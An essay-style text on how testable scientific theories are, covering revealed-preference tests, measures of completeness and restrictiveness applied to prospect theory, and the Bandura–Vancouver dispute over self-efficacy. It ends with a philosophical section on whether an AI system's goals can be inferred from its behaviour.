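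The power of a test is the probability that it would detect a failure if the theory were false in a stated way. Against random spending, this test has a power of 1/9. A buyer who pays no attention to what she wants will pass eight times out of nine, so we learn almost nothing about her when she passes. The power would be zero if prices had stayed the same and her income had doubled, because she could not have violated GARP whatever she bought.

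Power also depends on the alternative it is measured against. A buyer who has never compared apples with oranges might spend half her money on each out of habit. She will pass GARP on any number of budgets, because her purchases are the ones that would maximise the number of apples multiplied by the number of oranges. Passing GARP therefore does not show that preferences produced a person's choices, although failing it can show that the choices fit no stable set of preferences.

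In 1991 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a measure of predictive success that accounts for how easy a test is to pass. It is the share of people who pass minus the share of possible outcomes that the theory allows. For the fruit test, the theory allows 8/9 of the possible outcomes, so if 95 buyers in 100 pass, its predictive success is 0.95 − 0.89, or 0.06. For the student's ten evenings, the cut-off theory allows 11 records in 1,024, so if 60 students in 100 behave as it predicts, its predictive success is 0.60 − 0.01, or 0.59. The cut-off theory scores much higher even though it fails far more often. A negative score means that people fit a theory less often than random choice would.

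In 2011 Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford applied Selten's measure to a survey of Spanish households. Nearly all the households' purchases satisfied GARP, but so would the purchases of nearly all households that spent at random, because prices and incomes had not changed in ways that gave households much chance to violate it. A researcher who reported only the pass rate would have thought the theory was very successful.

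### Twenty-five budgets

Experimenters can make the test harder through their choice of budgets. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a large experiment of this kind with 1,182 members of a Dutch household panel. Each person made 25 decisions. In each, a computer drew a line at random, and the person chose a point on it, which divided tokens between a blue account and a red account. Only one account would pay out, and each was equally likely to do so. According to the paper's appendix, every line met at least one axis at 50 tokens or more and neither axis above 100, so the exchange rate between the accounts varied a good deal. The 25 lines form 300 pairs on which a person could contradict herself, and someone who chose at random would almost certainly do so at least once.

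Because one slip is enough to violate GARP, the researchers used a score devised by Afriat that measures how bad the violations are. The score is the fraction of a person's budgets that remains when all of them are cut by the same proportion, just enough to remove her contradictions. The fruit buyer's score is 0.8 because, if her budget each day were counted as only $8, the other day's bundle would no longer cost less than her budget, and her choices would be consistent. In the Dutch experiment the average score was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a person's contradictions.

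Taken strictly, the claim that everybody maximises a stable utility function was false of these people, though many came fairly close. An economist can keep the claim by counting anyone who scores above 0.95 as consistent, but should then work out how many random choosers would also score above 0.95, because a looser test is easier to pass by chance.

People whose scores were one standard deviation higher had, on average, 15–19% more household wealth. An earlier version of the study, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2011), reported that this difference changed little after accounting for income, education, family structure, risk tolerance and personality test results. It also reported that people with more income and education made more consistent choices, as did younger people. These findings don't prove that consistent choices make people rich, since people who manage money every day may simply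 be better at a task about dividing tokens. But the scores were calculated without using household wealth, so the correlation is some evidence that they measure more than random mouse errors.

A person can get a perfect score without choosing sensibly. Someone who put every token in the blue account in all 25 rounds would score 1, because her choices would maximise a utility function that gives almost all its weight to blue. Yet the accounts were equally likely to pay, so whenever blue tokens cost more than red ones, putting everything in red would have given her the same chance of a larger payoff.

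We can rule this out by adding the assumption that people care only about how much money they might get and how likely they are to get it. Suppose the fruit in the earlier example is replaced by tokens, with blue at $1 and red at $2 on Monday. Choosing 2 blue and 4 red now violates the theory by itself, because 4 blue and 2 red is an equally good gamble and costs $8 instead of $10. A random chooser makes this kind of mistake whenever she spends less than a third of her money on the cheaper tokens. Over two days, she violates the theory at least once with probability 1 − (2/3)<sup>2</sup>, or 5/9, so the extra assumption raises the power of the test from 1/9 to 5/9 with the same two budgets.

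### Completeness

Selten's measure works well for theories that divide outcomes into allowed and forbidden ones, but badly for theories that predict numbers from a formula with adjustable parameters. Einsiedler (2026) explains why in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*. Suppose a theory with three parameters predicts how much people will pay for each of 25 gambles. Its possible predictions form a surface in a space of 25 dimensions, and the surface has no volume, just as a line drawn on paper has no area. Selten's measure therefore treats the theory as allowing nothing, even if the surface winds through the whole space and comes close to every point in it.

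Economists have therefore proposed two measures based on distance. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, defined the completeness of a theory as the share of the predictable variation in the data that it captures:

completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the theory) / (error of a naive rule − lowest achievable error)

A theory scores 0 if it predicts no better than the naive rule and 1 if it predicts as well as possible from the same information. With a lot of data, researchers can estimate the lowest achievable error by machine learning or by predicting the average answer to each question. They need this benchmark because some things are hard for any theory to predict. Past prices are little help in predicting tomorrow's share prices, so even the best theory based on them would have a large error, whereas a theory of planetary motion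 with the same error would be very poor.

Fudenberg and his colleagues applied the measure to how people value gambles, how they play a game for the first time, and how they try to make up random sequences. The best-known test is of cumulative prospect theory, a later version of prospect theory. For gambles with no possible losses, the theory assumes that each extra franc matters less than the last and that people distort probabilities, usually by giving too much weight to small ones.

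An example will show how it makes a prediction. In an experiment in Zurich in 2003, 179 people said what sure amount they would accept instead of each of 25 gambles. One gamble paid 20 Swiss francs with a probability of 0.95 and otherwise nothing. Someone who knew only that the answer must lie between 0 and 20 might guess 10. The expected payout is 19. Under prospect theory the sure amount is

20 × *w*<sup>1/α</sup>, where *w* = δ*p*<sup>γ</sup> / (δ*p*<sup>γ</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>γ</sup>)

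Here *p* is the probability of winning, α describes how quickly extra money loses its appeal, and γ and δ describe how people distort probabilities. In a separate Zurich experiment in 2006, the larger of two groups had values of 0.90 for α, 0.43 for γ and 0.86 for δ. With these values, *w* is 0.753 and the predicted amount is 14.60 francs. The average answer in 2003 was 15.16 francs.

Across all 25 gambles, Einsiedler reports a mean squared error of 133.69 for guessing the midpoint, 63.70 for prospect theory with its parameters fitted to other people in the same experiment, and 61.70 for the best achievable prediction. Prospect theory's completeness is therefore 69.99 divided by 71.99, or 0.97. If the naive rule is instead to guess the expected payout, which has an error of 98.19, completeness is about 0.95, consistent with what Fudenberg and his colleagues found.

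Although prospect theory has a completeness of 0.97, its error is still almost half that of guessing the midpoint. The remaining error comes mostly from differences between people who face the same gamble, which no rule based only on prizes and probabilities could predict. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) concludes that researchers should look for a better formula when completeness is low. When it is already close to 1, they need to measure something new, such as a person's age or mood, because a better formula can hardly help.

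### Restrictiveness

A theory can also be complete because it is flexible enough to fit anything. To check for this, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, generate many random patterns of behaviour, fit the theory to each, and measure how far the best-fitting version is from the pattern. The theory's restrictiveness is near 0 if it fits all the patterns closely, and higher if it fits most of them badly. Unlike Popper's comparison of circles with ellipses, this measure also works for theories that forbid different things.

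Einsiedler calculated restrictiveness for four theories on the Zurich gambles, using 1,000 invented patterns in which each answer was equally likely to fall anywhere between the two prizes. On her scale, the single rule "always answer the midpoint" scores 0.25, and the most extreme rule possible scores 1. Disappointment aversion, one of the four, is a theory on which people usually give less weight to the better prize because they dread missing it. She also asked how well each theory predicts if nobody fits it to the new data and its parameters come from earlier research:

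| Theory | Parameters | Restrictiveness of the formula | Completeness, fitted | Completeness for gains, earlier values | Completeness for losses, earlier values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payout | 0 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Expected utility | 1 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.52 | −0.51 |
| Disappointment aversion | 2 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.02 | −2.04 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 3 | 0.14 | 0.97 | 0.64 | −0.29 |

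Prospect theory has by far the best fit and also the most flexible formula. Its flexibility doesn't explain all of its fit, because it fits real behaviour much better than it fits random patterns of invented behaviour. On the invented behaviour, the error of the best version of prospect theory is 0.14/0.25, or 56%, of the midpoint rule's error, so it removes 44% of that error. On real behaviour, it removes 97% of the error that any rule could remove.

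A theory's restrictiveness score depends heavily on how it is calculated. Prospect theory's score rises from 0.14 to 0.29 if we divide its error on the invented patterns by the expected payout's error instead of the most extreme rule's. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang also compared theories with the expected payout, but they invented only patterns that obey some basic rules of sensible choice. They reported scores from 0.28 to 0.92 for versions of prospect theory and disappointment aversion. The same formula may therefore score 0.28 in one study and 0.14 in another, so the ranking of theories within a study is more useful than the scores.

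### The theory as people hold it

The last two columns of the table matter more for testability than the fit does. When a researcher fits a theory to the data, a good fit is not very surprising. But economists who believe in prospect theory also have views about its parameters, based on hundreds of published estimates, and could use them to predict behavior in a new experiment. Einsiedler treats these views as part of the theory. She draws parameters at random from the range that earlier research makes plausible and scores the resulting predictions.

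For gambles that can only win money, prospect theory keeps about two thirds of its completeness under this treatment. Disappointment aversion loses nearly all of it, though its fitted version did slightly better than expected utility. The result is not completely independent of the data, because the meta-analysis she used for prospect theory, which pools 812 estimates from 166 papers, includes the Zurich study. This overlap would matter more if the study made up a larger share of the pool.

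The same people also valued 25 gambles that could only lose money. On these, prospect theory with its usual parameters did worse than guessing the midpoint, while predicting the expected payout did better. When researchers fit prospect theory to the losses, its completeness is 0.98, even higher than for gains, so the fit alone would not reveal this failure. Einsiedler attributes the failure mainly to the two largest gambles, where people avoided risk more than the formula predicts with its usual parameters.

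This also shows that broadening a theory can make it less accurate. Prospect theory would make fewer predictions and get more of them right if it were applied only to gains. Extending it to losses rules out more behaviour but lowers its average success from 0.32 to 0.17, on a scale where a kind of gamble the theory makes no claims about counts as 0. The expected payout scores 0.44, although it has no parameters to adjust and few economists would defend it as a theory of how people value risk.

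Most of prospect theory's restrictiveness comes from its parameter values, not its formula. Fixing the parameters at values from earlier research raises its overall restrictiveness from 0.14 to 0.96. If we instead choose them blindly from the whole range the literature allows, its completeness for gains is −0.50, so the formula alone predicts worse than the midpoint does. People who say that prospect theory predicts behaviour under risk therefore need to say which parameter values they mean.

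A theory that is nearly complete for the average person can still describe most people poorly. A single version of prospect theory predicts the average answer to a gamble very well, but people's answers to the same gamble vary widely. When Einsiedler scored theories on how well they predict this spread, the best single version reached only 0.29, while a mixture of versions, fitted to the same group, reached 0.89.

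### Flexible models of the mind

Psychologists have had a similar argument about Bayesian models, which explain perception and judgement as sensible inferences from prior expectations and evidence. Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, complain that modellers adjust the expectations to fit the results. One model explained why objects look slower in poor light by assuming that people expect things to move slowly. When experiments showed that fast objects can look faster in poor light, defenders answered that a different expectation would fit that result. Bowers and Davis say modellers adjust people's goals in the same way. Goalkeepers stop more penalties if they wait to see where the ball goes, but they nearly always jump early, and researchers explained this as the best choice for someone who also wants to look as if he is trying. If goalkeepers had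 waited, researchers could have explained that as the best choice for someone who wants to stop the ball. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, reply that particular models can fail even though the general approach can't, that rival approaches have just as many things to adjust, and that Bayesians at least have to state theirs openly. They add that some modellers work out people's likely expectations from measurements of the world instead of choosing them to fit. In their rejoinder, Bowers and Davis (2012) object that researchers still treat a model's success as evidence that people are close to optimal. That objection is fair wherever a failure would only have led to another model. But the two sides could test whether Bayesian models are more flexible than their rivals by fitting both to invented data.

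### Models and the frameworks behind them

We can use these measures only once someone has said exactly what the theory is about. To calculate completeness, Einsiedler had to fix the gambles, the answers people could give and the facts that a prediction could use. Her results are scores for four formulas applied to prizes and probabilities, not for the idea that people pursue what they value in light of what they expect, which is compatible with all four. Someone who holds that idea can switch to prospect theory if expected utility predicts badly, and can let people's attitude to risk depend on the stakes if prospect theory fails for losses.

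We could score the framework by treating it as the set of all models that its holders would accept. It would then be at most as restrictive as its most permissive model, because each added model gives every invented pattern another chance of a close match. If the holders accept Shah's utility function, every pattern matches perfectly and restrictiveness is 0. Otherwise, they have to say which utility functions they reject and why, and most have never drawn up such a list.

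Theories that exist only in words are harder still to score. Researchers can measure how much a verbal rule excludes if it is precise enough. For example, the rule that nobody should value a gamble below one that is plainly worse has a restrictiveness of 0.05 on Einsiedler's scale. But Bandura's claim that people with more confidence in their abilities will try harder leaves open how much harder, at which tasks, and what else has to stay the same. A psychologist has to settle all of that before anyone can calculate a score, so the score will depend partly on the psychologist's choices.

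## Whether a failed prediction counts against the framework: the dispute over self-efficacy

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether evidence could count against Bandura's theory of agency, though nobody has calculated how much behaviour the theory excludes. Jan Smedslund, a Norwegian psychologist, thought its main claims were true by definition, so testing them was pointless. Jeffrey Vancouver, a psychologist at Ohio University, tested them and concluded that confidence can make people do worse, which Bandura disputed at length.

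### What Bandura claims

A student with an exam coming up can show all four core properties of agency that Bandura listed in 2007. She might plan four evenings of work (intentionality), imagine failing (forethought), feel annoyed with herself for skipping an evening (self-reactiveness), and wonder whether she is good at the subject (self-reflectiveness).

Her answer to that last question is her self-efficacy, the belief that she can do what a task requires. It differs from her expectations about outcomes, since she may be sure she can learn every formula and still doubt that this will get her a pass. Bandura put self-efficacy at the centre of his theory because he thought people have little reason to act or persevere without it. When he introduced the idea in 1977, he used it to explain why very different treatments for phobias work. He argued that handling a snake and watching somebody else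 handle one both helped patients by changing what they believed they could do.

The theory also covers effort. According to Bandura's *Self-efficacy mechanism in human agency* (1982), people who seriously doubt their abilities slacken or give up when a task becomes difficult, while confident people try harder. One study he cited was a leg-endurance contest that Robert Weinberg and colleagues ran in 1979. They told some people that their opponent had a knee injury and others that he was a track athlete, and rigged the contest so that everyone lost. Those who thought their opponent was injured held out longer. Since the researchers decided who heard which story, differences in strength are unlikely to explain the result.

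Bandura added the qualification that confidence may affect preparation differently from performance, because someone who feels supremely capable may see little need to prepare.

### Smedslund's theorems

In 1978 Smedslund restated Bandura's theory as 36 theorems, which he claimed to derive from the ordinary meanings of words such as "want", "can" and "try". In rough form, one derivation assumes that a student wants to study tonight more than she wants to do anything else, that she believes she can, and that nothing prevents her from trying. If she doesn't try, then either she wanted something else more, or she thought she couldn't study, or something prevented her. Each of these contradicts an assumption, so she must try. On Smedslund's view, testing this by experiment would be pointless because it follows from what the words mean.

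Bandura replied in the same journal that Smedslund had confused logical with empirical verification. Logic can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true of anybody, or what causes what. In *Recycling Misconceptions of Perceived Self-Efficacy* (1984), he repeated the causal claim that people's beliefs about their abilities contribute to what they achieve and do not merely predict it.

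Smedslund argued, here and in later papers, that a contrary result would not lead a psychologist to reject the theorem. If a person seemed to want to do something and to believe she could, but still didn't try, the psychologist would conclude that he had misjudged what she wanted or believed. Smedslund therefore thought the experiment could test only the psychologist's measurements.

Smedslund was right about the theorem, but it covers much less than Bandura's theory. It leaves open where the student's confidence comes from, how much difference it makes, and whether she would work harder if a teacher increased it. Smedslund's method also yields a theorem with the opposite conclusion. If the student wants to pass with as little work as possible, and becomes surer that she already knows the material, she will study less. Both theorems may be necessarily true, because they apply under different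 conditions. Analyzing the word "want" can't show which conditions hold, so someone still has to find that out to know whether boosting students' confidence will make them work more or less.

### Why confidence might lower effort

Vancouver works from perceptual control theory, itself a broad theory of behaviour, which William Powers set out in 1973. Its main idea, as Carey puts it in *PCT—Yeah?*, is that living things control their experiences rather than respond to stimuli. A driver who wants to stay in the middle of her lane compares where the car seems to be with where she wants it, and steers until the difference disappears. If a gust of wind pushes the car, she steers more. Her movements vary to keep her view of the road constant.

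The same loop predicts that a student who overrates her preparation will study less and get a lower mark. Suppose she wants an 80, is currently prepared well enough for a 60, and gains 4 marks from each hour of work. If she judges her preparation correctly, she will study for five hours and get her 80. If she overrates it by 8 marks, she will think she is starting at 68, stop after three hours, and get a 72.

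Her mark was lower because she was overconfident. If she really had been prepared for a 68, three hours would have been enough, and confidence would have saved her time without lowering her mark.

Confidence can also raise her goal. Vancouver writes in *Response to Bandura* that both theories predict that confident people accept harder goals and that harder goals improve performance. Suppose the overconfident student now aims for 90. She believes she is starting at 68, studies for five and a half hours until she believes she has reached 90, and gets an 82. In this example, confidence helps if it raises her goal by more than it inflates her estimate of her preparation. Bandura emphasises the effect on goals. He and Edwin Locke object in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003) that control theory concentrates on how people close gaps, although people also create them by setting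 themselves new challenges.

### Mastermind, exams and moving squares

Vancouver first looked for a negative effect with the game Mastermind, in which a player uses feedback on each guess to try to work out a hidden pattern of colours. The pattern changes with every game, but the method for finding it stays the same. Vancouver, Thompson and Williams (2001), in *The changing signs in the relationships among self-efficacy, personal goals, and performance*, followed the same people from one game to the next. Doing well made them more confident, but when they were more confident than usual, they tended to do worse in the next game.

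In the first of the two studies in that paper, people who reported higher goals also did worse, which neither theory predicts. Bandura took this as a sign that something was wrong with the task. Vancouver instead suspected the question about goals. People who had been playing badly may not have wanted to look silly by claiming a high goal, so they gave a forecast of how they would do. He checked this by assigning goals in a second study. People with harder assigned goals did better, as both theories predict, while the goals people reported were still negatively related to their performance. This is a good way to defend an auxiliary assumption, because the second study could have shown that he was wrong.

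In *Two studies examining the negative effect of self-efficacy on performance*, Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues (2002) used an experiment to test whether self-efficacy affects performance, because a negative correlation alone could not show this. They manipulated self-efficacy for 43 of 87 undergraduates, and the manipulation had a negative effect on performance in the next game. In their other study, 104 undergraduates reported between games their self-efficacy and how confident they were that they had taken the earlier feedback into account. Higher self-efficacy was associated with overconfidence about the feedback, and so with more logical errors. This supports the proposed explanation as well as the effect, since a player who thinks she has already considered the clues has no reason to go over them again.

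Vancouver and Kendall (2006), in *When self-efficacy negatively relates to motivation and performance in a learning context*, surveyed 63 undergraduates in a real course about two days before each of five exams. The students said what grade they would get if they took the exam immediately and how long they planned to study. When a student was more confident than usual, she planned to study less and did slightly worse. Yet students who were more confident in general got better grades than the others.

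A 2008 experiment by Vancouver and two colleagues found positive and negative effects of self-efficacy in the same task. As Beck and Schmidt describe it in *Negative Relationships Between Self-Efficacy and Performance Can Be Adaptive* (2015), people had three minutes to click on moving squares that appeared on a screen one at a time. Before each square appeared, they learned its size and chose how long to spend on it, from zero to ten seconds. They were more likely to skip small squares, which they doubted they could hit. But if they decided to try, they set aside more time for small squares than for large ones.

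This pattern is more informative than a simple negative correlation because it would contradict both the claim that confidence always increases effort and the claim that confidence always reduces it. However, the researchers changed people's confidence by changing the size of the squares, and small squares take longer to hit. People may have been responding only to the difficulty of the task, not to their beliefs about themselves.

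### Positive between people, negative within a person

Bandura and Locke answered the Mastermind studies with evidence from nine meta-analyses, which found that self-efficacy goes with better performance. But a positive correlation across people is compatible with a negative effect on each of them, as two students will show:

| | Confidence, exam 1 | Mark, exam 1 | Confidence, exam 2 | Mark, exam 2 |
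|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 90 | 90 | 86 |
| Ben | 55 | 68 | 65 | 64 |

Ana's average confidence is 85 and Ben's is 60, and their average marks are 88 and 66. A researcher who compares them will find that the more confident student gets higher marks, but this may be because Ana is better at the subject and knows it. When their confidence rose by 10 points, each of them lost 4 marks.

Vancouver reports the same pattern in his own data. Players with higher average self-efficacy had higher average performance, with a correlation of .54, even though their confidence seemed to hurt their performance from one game to the next. He argues that ability explains the correlation, because able people do well, notice it, and become confident. He adds that when researchers compare people with the same earlier performance, the relation between self-efficacy and later performance is usually negligible.

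Bandura objects to comparing different people while holding their past performance fixed. If confidence helped them do well before, this removes part of the effect that researchers want to measure. Vancouver accepts that this could be right, so he compares each person with themselves over time, since a student's ability is unlikely to change much between one exam and the next.

Comparing each student's marks with her own average can itself produce a negative correlation. If she takes two exams and one mark is above her average, the other must be below it. With five exams, if marks vary only by luck around a constant level, any two of them will have a correlation of −0.25 once measured from her average. So if a good mark makes her more confident, her confidence will seem to lower her next mark even when it has no effect. When Bandura reanalysed the exam data, he apparently found that a good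 mark tended to precede a worse one. Vancouver suggests that the good mark raised confidence, which then lowered the next mark, though he admits that such an indirect effect should be weak. Luck alone may explain the pattern. This doubt does not apply in the same way to the 2002 experiment, in which the researchers changed some players' confidence themselves.

### Twenty deficiencies

Bandura returned to the dispute in 2012 with a 36-page editorial in the *Journal of Management*. One of its tables listed 20 "methodological deficiencies" in the two Mastermind papers, the exam study, and the experiment with the squares. The journal gave Vancouver five pages to respond, so he answered the list on his website. He judged 15 of the complaints false or mostly false, and the other five true but trivial.

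Some of Bandura's objections look trivial. He complained that Vancouver and Kendall had converted exam scores into grades, which loses information. They used 11 grade levels, and Vancouver calculates that correcting for the loss would increase the effects by 1.2%. Bandura also said that the researchers in a study using the game Mastermind had thrown out participants who solved a pattern on the first guess. Vancouver says they threw out only those games, because a correct first guess is pure luck.

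The complaint about outdated software had more effect on the result. When Vancouver reran the exam data with a newer program, the *p*-value for the negative effect on grades rose from .046 to .051, just above the usual threshold of .05. He treats this as proof that the threshold is silly, which is fair, but the evidence for an effect on grades was weak in both analyses. Vancouver says he never expected an effect on grades, because students would have to misjudge themselves badly, and that he looked for one only because a reviewer asked. A faint effect should not count for much in favour of his theory if finding none would not have counted against it. The effect he did predict, on planned study time, remained negative with the new software.

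Other complaints are reasonable doubts about auxiliary assumptions. Vancouver and Kendall measured self-efficacy with a single question and relied on students to remember how long they had studied. Vancouver is probably right that rough measures usually weaken an effect and seldom create one. He had a less satisfying answer to Bandura's objection that the 2001 paper never measured the discrepancy that was supposed to drive people's behaviour. He replied that much of a feedback loop works subconsciously, so asking people about it is unlikely to help. This may be true, but it makes perceptual control theory harder to test as well. If nobody can measure the gap between a player's goal and her perception, a theorist can assume whatever gap would explain how hard she tried. The logical errors in the 2002 study are useful because they give some indirect evidence of what the players were neglecting.

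Bandura objected to the games on different grounds, saying they suffered from "random sequential disconnectedness", a phrase Vancouver had trouble interpreting. If it meant that winning at Mastermind is a matter of luck, the data contradict it, since some people were consistently better than others. Bandura also wrote that nothing in these tasks was "incrementally learnable", so self-efficacy could not help people improve gradually. If this is a claim about when self-efficacy has its positive effect, it puts a new limit on the theory's scope rather than casting doubt on the experiments. Vancouver noticed this, but thought Bandura was more likely introducing a red herring.

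The limit can be tested, so it is not ad hoc. If it holds, the negative effect should disappear when people can learn from one attempt to the next. Bandura cannot use it against the exam study, because the students in that study were learning course material. His table lists the objection only against the three papers that used games.

Bandura had a better reply available for the exam study. In 1982 he had already written that highly confident people may see little need to prepare, and studying for an exam is preparation. He drew this distinction long before Vancouver's experiments, so he could not have invented it to explain away their results. But a theory on which confidence increases effort during a task and may reduce it beforehand rules out fewer results than one on which confidence always increases effort. It also needs a rule for telling preparation from performance. Thinking through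 the clues in Mastermind seems to be part of playing the game, so the distinction does not clearly account for the theory's failed prediction there.

### What later studies found

*Revisiting the Within-Person Self-Efficacy and Performance Relation* (2006) reports two studies, one with course exams and one with a computer task, that supported neither side. People became more confident after doing well, but, contrary to Bandura's theory, greater confidence did not improve their later performance.

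Sitzmann and Yeo (2013), in *A Meta‐Analytic Investigation of the Within‐Person Self‐Efficacy Domain*, pooled studies that followed the same people over time. Self-efficacy and performance correlated at .23 after correction for measurement error, which appeared to support Bandura. But people who practise a task usually get better at it and more confident at the same time, which would produce a positive correlation even if confidence had no effect. When Sitzmann and Yeo removed each person's steady trend, the correlation fell to .06, too small to distinguish from zero. The correlation between past performance and later self-efficacy was about .4. They concluded that the apparent effect of self-efficacy on performance was spurious.

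That conclusion is a little too strong. Bandura could object, as he did to holding past performance fixed, that confidence may be part of why people steadily improve, so removing the trend would remove some of confidence's effect. An average near zero could also result from a positive effect in some conditions and a negative one in others. Still, the result makes it hard to maintain that raising a person's confidence generally makes her do better next time. Nor does it support the view that confidence generally makes her do worse.

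A 2018 meta-analysis by Kate Talsma and colleagues estimated how much students' self-efficacy and academic results influence each other. Both effects were positive, but earlier results influenced later self-efficacy about three times as much as earlier self-efficacy influenced later results, with standardised coefficients of roughly .2 and .07. The pooled studies mostly compared different students, so they don't show what happens when one student's confidence changes.

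Later experiments have made it clearer when a negative effect is likely. *Finding a Between-Person Negative Effect of Self-Efficacy on Performance* (2014) compared people whose confidence researchers had manipulated to different levels. The more confident people were less motivated and did lower-quality work, but took on more tasks, apparently because they spent less effort on each. So the sign of the effect does not depend only on whether researchers compare different people or follow the same people over time.

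Beck and Schmidt argue that spending less effort on each task can be sensible. In their first study, people took a mathematics test, and high self-efficacy led them to spend less time on each problem mainly when time was short. Under that pressure, people who spent a moderate amount of time on each problem did best overall, because time spent on one left less for the others. In a second study, Beck and Schmidt manipulated self-efficacy and again found that people used it to divide their time between competing demands. Bandura had described negative effects of self-efficacy as "self-debilitating", but a student who correctly decides that she knows enough chemistry and spends the evening on physics may get a slightly lower chemistry mark without having debilitated herself.

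Theorists have tried to reconcile the two effects. Bledow's *Demand-perception and self-motivation as opponent processes* proposes that people alternate between noticing what a task demands and motivating themselves to do it, and links these shifts to their moods. His model can account for the conflicting findings, but so could any model with one process that raises effort and another that lowers it. It becomes testable when researchers use people's moods to predict which process will dominate. In 2017, Vancouver and Justin Purl published a computer model in which self-efficacy raises the chance that people take on a goal but lowers the effort they then devote to it. The model reproduced a pattern from an earlier experiment, in which the effect of self-efficacy depended on how clear people's feedback was. It was fitted to a known result and did not predict a new one, but writing a program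 at least requires stating how large each effect should be.

### What the negative effect refutes

If confidence sometimes reduces effort, then the claim that more confident people try harder is not a necessary truth. Smedslund could keep such a theorem true by adding the condition that the person doesn't think she has already done enough. But to predict how praise will affect her class, a teacher would then have to ask or watch her students to find out how many think they have done enough.

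The four core properties are easy to reconcile with the failed prediction. A student who takes an evening off because she feels ready for her exam has a goal, looks ahead, and judges her own abilities, so she is a good example of an agent in Bandura's sense. The properties are like what Lakatos called a hard core, and Bandura looked for the fault elsewhere, as Duhem would have expected.

His claim that self-efficacy is the central mechanism of agency is more open to refutation. The pooled correlation of .06 suggests that changes in a person's confidence explain little of how her performance varies from one attempt to the next. But people skipped the squares they doubted they could hit, as expected if self-efficacy mainly affects what people attempt. The claim would be in serious doubt if experiments that changed people's confidence, without changing the task's difficulty, did not affect what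 they attempted either.

The negative effect does not establish perceptual control theory either. The rational choice theorist also expected the student to go to work if she thought she already knew the material, and he predicted this without a feedback loop. To favour one theory over the other, researchers would need a case where the theories predict different outcomes. If the shift paid more, for instance, he would expect her to stop studying sooner, whereas under a simple control loop with a fixed goal, she would keep studying until she felt ready.

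## Whether the goals of an AI system can be established by evidence

Bandura and Vancouver disagreed about how confidence affects a student, but neither doubted that she had goals, and either could have asked her what they were. With an AI system, people disagree about whether it has goals at all. A large language model, a program that learns to predict text, will readily answer questions about what it wants, but it learned to talk about wanting from text that people wrote, and its answers may differ between users. Asking it is therefore not much help, and anyone who claims that it has a goal needs other evidence.

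### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. An engineer could study the circuits and work out where the current will flow. A programmer could read the code and work out what the machine will do. The computer's opponent could assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and conclude that it will take the queen he has just left undefended. Dennett called this last method the intentional stance. He counted anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" as a system with beliefs and goals, a definition quoted in *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025).

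We can test a claim about a system's goal by checking whether the goal helps us predict its behaviour. If a chess computer kept ignoring undefended queens, that would be evidence against the claim that it wants to win. But this standard is easy to meet, since we can predict a thermostat fairly well by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a harder test, in which the supposed goal must predict behaviour in many arrangements. A thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater will respond to a cold room by making it colder, whereas a person who wanted a warm room would notice and switch the air conditioner off.

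For Dennett, a system is an agent if its behaviour can be successfully explained from the intentional stance. List treats that success as evidence of agency rather than its definition, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. The two views can differ over a machine that plays good chess by looking up each position in an enormous table of replies. By Dennett's definition the machine wants to win, because it is as predictable as any chess computer. On List's view, discovering the table could be evidence that it does not.

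List thinks that an AI system would have free will if it were an intentional agent, had alternatives to choose from, and acted because of its intentions. Quoting two other philosophers, he calls it "largely an empirical matter" whether AI systems have beliefs and similar states. Critics say that language models only string words together by statistical patterns. List replies that a system that learns only to predict words may still acquire beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps it predict them, and researchers can look for such a picture.

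Researchers can also test whether a system's intentions cause its actions. According to List, an intention makes the difference to an action if the system would not have acted without it, and would act the same way with it in similar circumstances. So researchers can try to change the inner state and see whether the action changes. List's condition about alternatives is harder to test. He argues that explaining what a system does as a choice requires us to credit it with alternatives, so we assume them in giving the explanation and can't use it to show that they exist.

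### Odd goals or bad planning

Suppose a robot has a red button and a blue button and always presses red. At least three explanations fit:

| Value of pressing red | Value of pressing blue | How the robot chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | It presses the button with the higher value |
| 0 | 1 | It presses the button with the lower value |
| 0 | 0 | It presses red whatever the values are |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that explanations like these exist for any behaviour. They describe an agent by a reward function, which is how much it values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes any biases and mistakes. Their first theorem is that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.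 The proof takes one line, because a planner may ignore the reward function and simply produce the behaviour, as in the last row.

More observation alone does not establish an agent's goals. The rational choice theorist could offer a $50 prize to find out whether the student cared little about passing or expected little from studying, but he assumed that she planned sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, and even then the observer cannot infer the agent's goals without assumptions about how it plans.

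Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Any explanation that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so none can be much shorter than a bare description of the behaviour. Explanations like the three in the table are hardly longer than that, but one that people would find sensible is longer because it must also say which of the agent's actions were mistakes. Reversing both its values and its planner, as the second row does to the first, gives an explanation of about the same length on which the agent wants the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann cannot prove that the sensible explanation is longer in every programming language, because someone could design a language in which it is very short, but they give strong reasons to expect it to be longer in any reasonable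 language.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) conclude that inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour requires assumptions about how it plans or what it values, and that behaviour alone cannot supply these assumptions. Without them, a machine that served people by guessing their goals could not rule out a result at least half as bad as the worst possible one. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people often agree about who is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions.

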